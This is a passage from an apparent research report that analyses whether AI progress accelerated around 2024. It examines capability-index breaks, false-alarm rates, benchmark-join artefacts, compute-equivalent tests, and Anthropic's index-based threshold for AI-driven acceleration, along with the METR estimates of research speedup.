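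Ho and colleagues regard this as consistent with the April 2024 break in their index, where the yearly rise increased from 0.352 to 0.689 units. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the log horizon closely follows the index and both series track many of the same models. Any feature of those models that inflates one measure probably inflates the other.

Ho and colleagues tested their two-line procedure on simulated benchmark scores. With moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if it applied to all new models. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long. The size of the acceleration had little effect.

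False alarms are the larger problem. The false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the test caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a 20% prior probability of acceleration to about 40%. The historical record fell just short of the doubling that counts as an alarm.

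The date of the break also fits poorly with reasoning models as the cause. The break comes about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, although every model that advanced the index after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Progress may have sped up earlier for another reason, or reasoning models may have raised the index in a single step. Because the fit uses two lines that have to meet, it would represent a step as a steeper slope that starts too early.

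Both series may also share an artefact. The index joins older benchmarks to newer ones with about 1.5 times the average discrimination, which may have steepened its trend. METR's suite has a similar join. Roughly the shortest quarter of its tasks are single software steps, while most of the rest chain many steps. Because success on a long chain rises steeply with reliability per step, steady progress would look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. In METR's data, scores start to rise faster at about this point.

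One check supports this explanation. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in three other series and found it in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks. WeirdML has low discrimination and one fixed set of tasks, so it has no join between old and new tests. However, a single benchmark could miss a real acceleration if it did not test the skills that improved.

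The artefact is probably too small to explain the whole break. Even if the fit had completely missed a 1.5-fold increase in discrimination, a steady rise of 0.352 units a year would have appeared as 0.528, well below 0.689, and the fit should have removed part of the distortion. Without the penalty on large values, though, the difference in discrimination grows to about twofold, which would be enough to explain the whole break. The break could therefore be partly or wholly an artefact, and the scores alone don't show how much of it is.

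### What a compute-equivalent test would need

The test described earlier, of whether effective compute accelerated, would avoid the question of whether a point on the index changed size in 2024. Applying it to the break requires the slope on compute before and after the break, and the estimates of Ho and colleagues show why. The next table holds compute growth at 4.5-fold a year.

| | Before April 2024 | After, if the slope is unchanged | After, if the slope rose in step with the trend |
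|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise of the index | 0.352 | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| Slope on log compute | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.329 |
| Rise explained by compute | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.495 |
| Score residual | 0.099 | 0.436 | 0.194 |
| Compute-equivalent residual | 1.8-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 1.8-fold a year |

With an unchanged slope, the break means that methods began to improve far faster. If newer benchmarks only stretched the scale, they would also stretch the gains from compute, so the slope would double and the residual would stay the same.

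Of the three Llama families, only Llama 3.1 came out after April 2024, and it had the lowest slope, 0.12. That counts against the stretched scale. But applying this slope to the period after the break gives a residual of about 70-fold a year, above every range in the table of published estimates. It seems more likely that a slope estimated from four models is wrong than that methods improved this quickly.

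Better evidence would come from a developer that trained several sizes of model with one recent recipe and tested them all on the benchmarks released since 2024. Researchers would also need the training compute of the leading models on both sides of the break, including the compute for reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues list training compute since 2024 and post-training compute among the figures they want AI companies to publish. Without those figures, researchers have to estimate compute, and a threefold error for the newest model changes the yearly rate over an 18-month window about twofold. That could make the pace appear to double, or hide a real doubling.

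The models should also spend similar amounts of compute on each answer. Otherwise the test would count longer reasoning as a saving in training compute.

### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

Anthropic uses an output index to decide whether its own models call for stronger safeguards. Its safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI.

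In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fits two straight lines to the best models' scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Few benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic ECI scores are not comparable with those of the public index.

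The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models marked the break. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above its earlier trend, which rose by roughly 13.6 points a year. A single model that far above the trend can produce most of the range in the ratio by arithmetic alone, because the ratio depends on how long before that model the researcher places the break.

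| Time from the break to the new model | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 13.6 | 48 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 13.6 | 31 | 2.3 |
| 6 months | 13.6 | 25 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 13.6 | 19 | 1.4 |

The table also shows that after a single jump, the ratio falls towards one if later models return to the old pace, even though the scores stay above the old line. A researcher therefore can't tell a lasting acceleration from a one-time gain until several more models have come out.

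Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Most of the benchmarks were also easier than the model's level, so few determine its score. To check whether the break was unusual, the company refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the scores available at the time. This guards against mistaking incomplete testing of the newest model for a break.

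The slope ratio measures output without adjusting for compute, so it cannot separate better methods from a bigger training run. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If compute was above trend, the faster pace may be temporary. At the slopes of 4 to 6.5 points per log unit used earlier, training compute 2.4 to 4.3 times above the trend would account for the whole 5.8 points, assuming a point on the Anthropic ECI is about as large as one on the public index. The paper also warns that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

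Anthropic accepted that its trajectory had bent upwards but denied that AI had doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the advance, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic kept the details confidential, sharing more only with external reviewers. The company also pointed out that the index is backward-looking. A bend that ends with Mythos Preview would reflect the help of earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in its successors.

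By September 2026, scores from later models had changed the result. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 on the Anthropic ECI (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0), compared with 160.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.5 for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upwards once and that progress had since continued at roughly the old pace. The three scores span 2.5 points, much less than the width of any one model's interval. Anthropic, like Epoch AI, refits its index with every update, so values from different system cards do not belong in one series.

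In July, Anthropic likewise found that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that internal measures still showed no sustained doubling. The public cannot assess many of those measures because Anthropic removed them from the published version of its risk report.

A second approach starts from people's productivity. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported with Mythos Preview speeds up overall progress less than twofold, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a power of productivity, this implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would speed up progress only 1.3-fold. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, suspected that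 even the fourfold figure was too high.

METR's later estimate was much larger than 1.3. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the next system card, reports that METR put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9-fold, and possibly as much as threefold. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the estimate is for a stronger internal model. The commentary argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently rule out a dramatic acceleration.

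The disagreement may come partly from the baseline. If METR compared research with AI to research without it, a 1.9-fold acceleration is compatible with an unchanged trend in the index. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed to about half its former pace. A 1.9-fold acceleration would then roughly restore the old pace and keep the slope ratio close to one. Anthropic similarly calls internal use of its models a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress.
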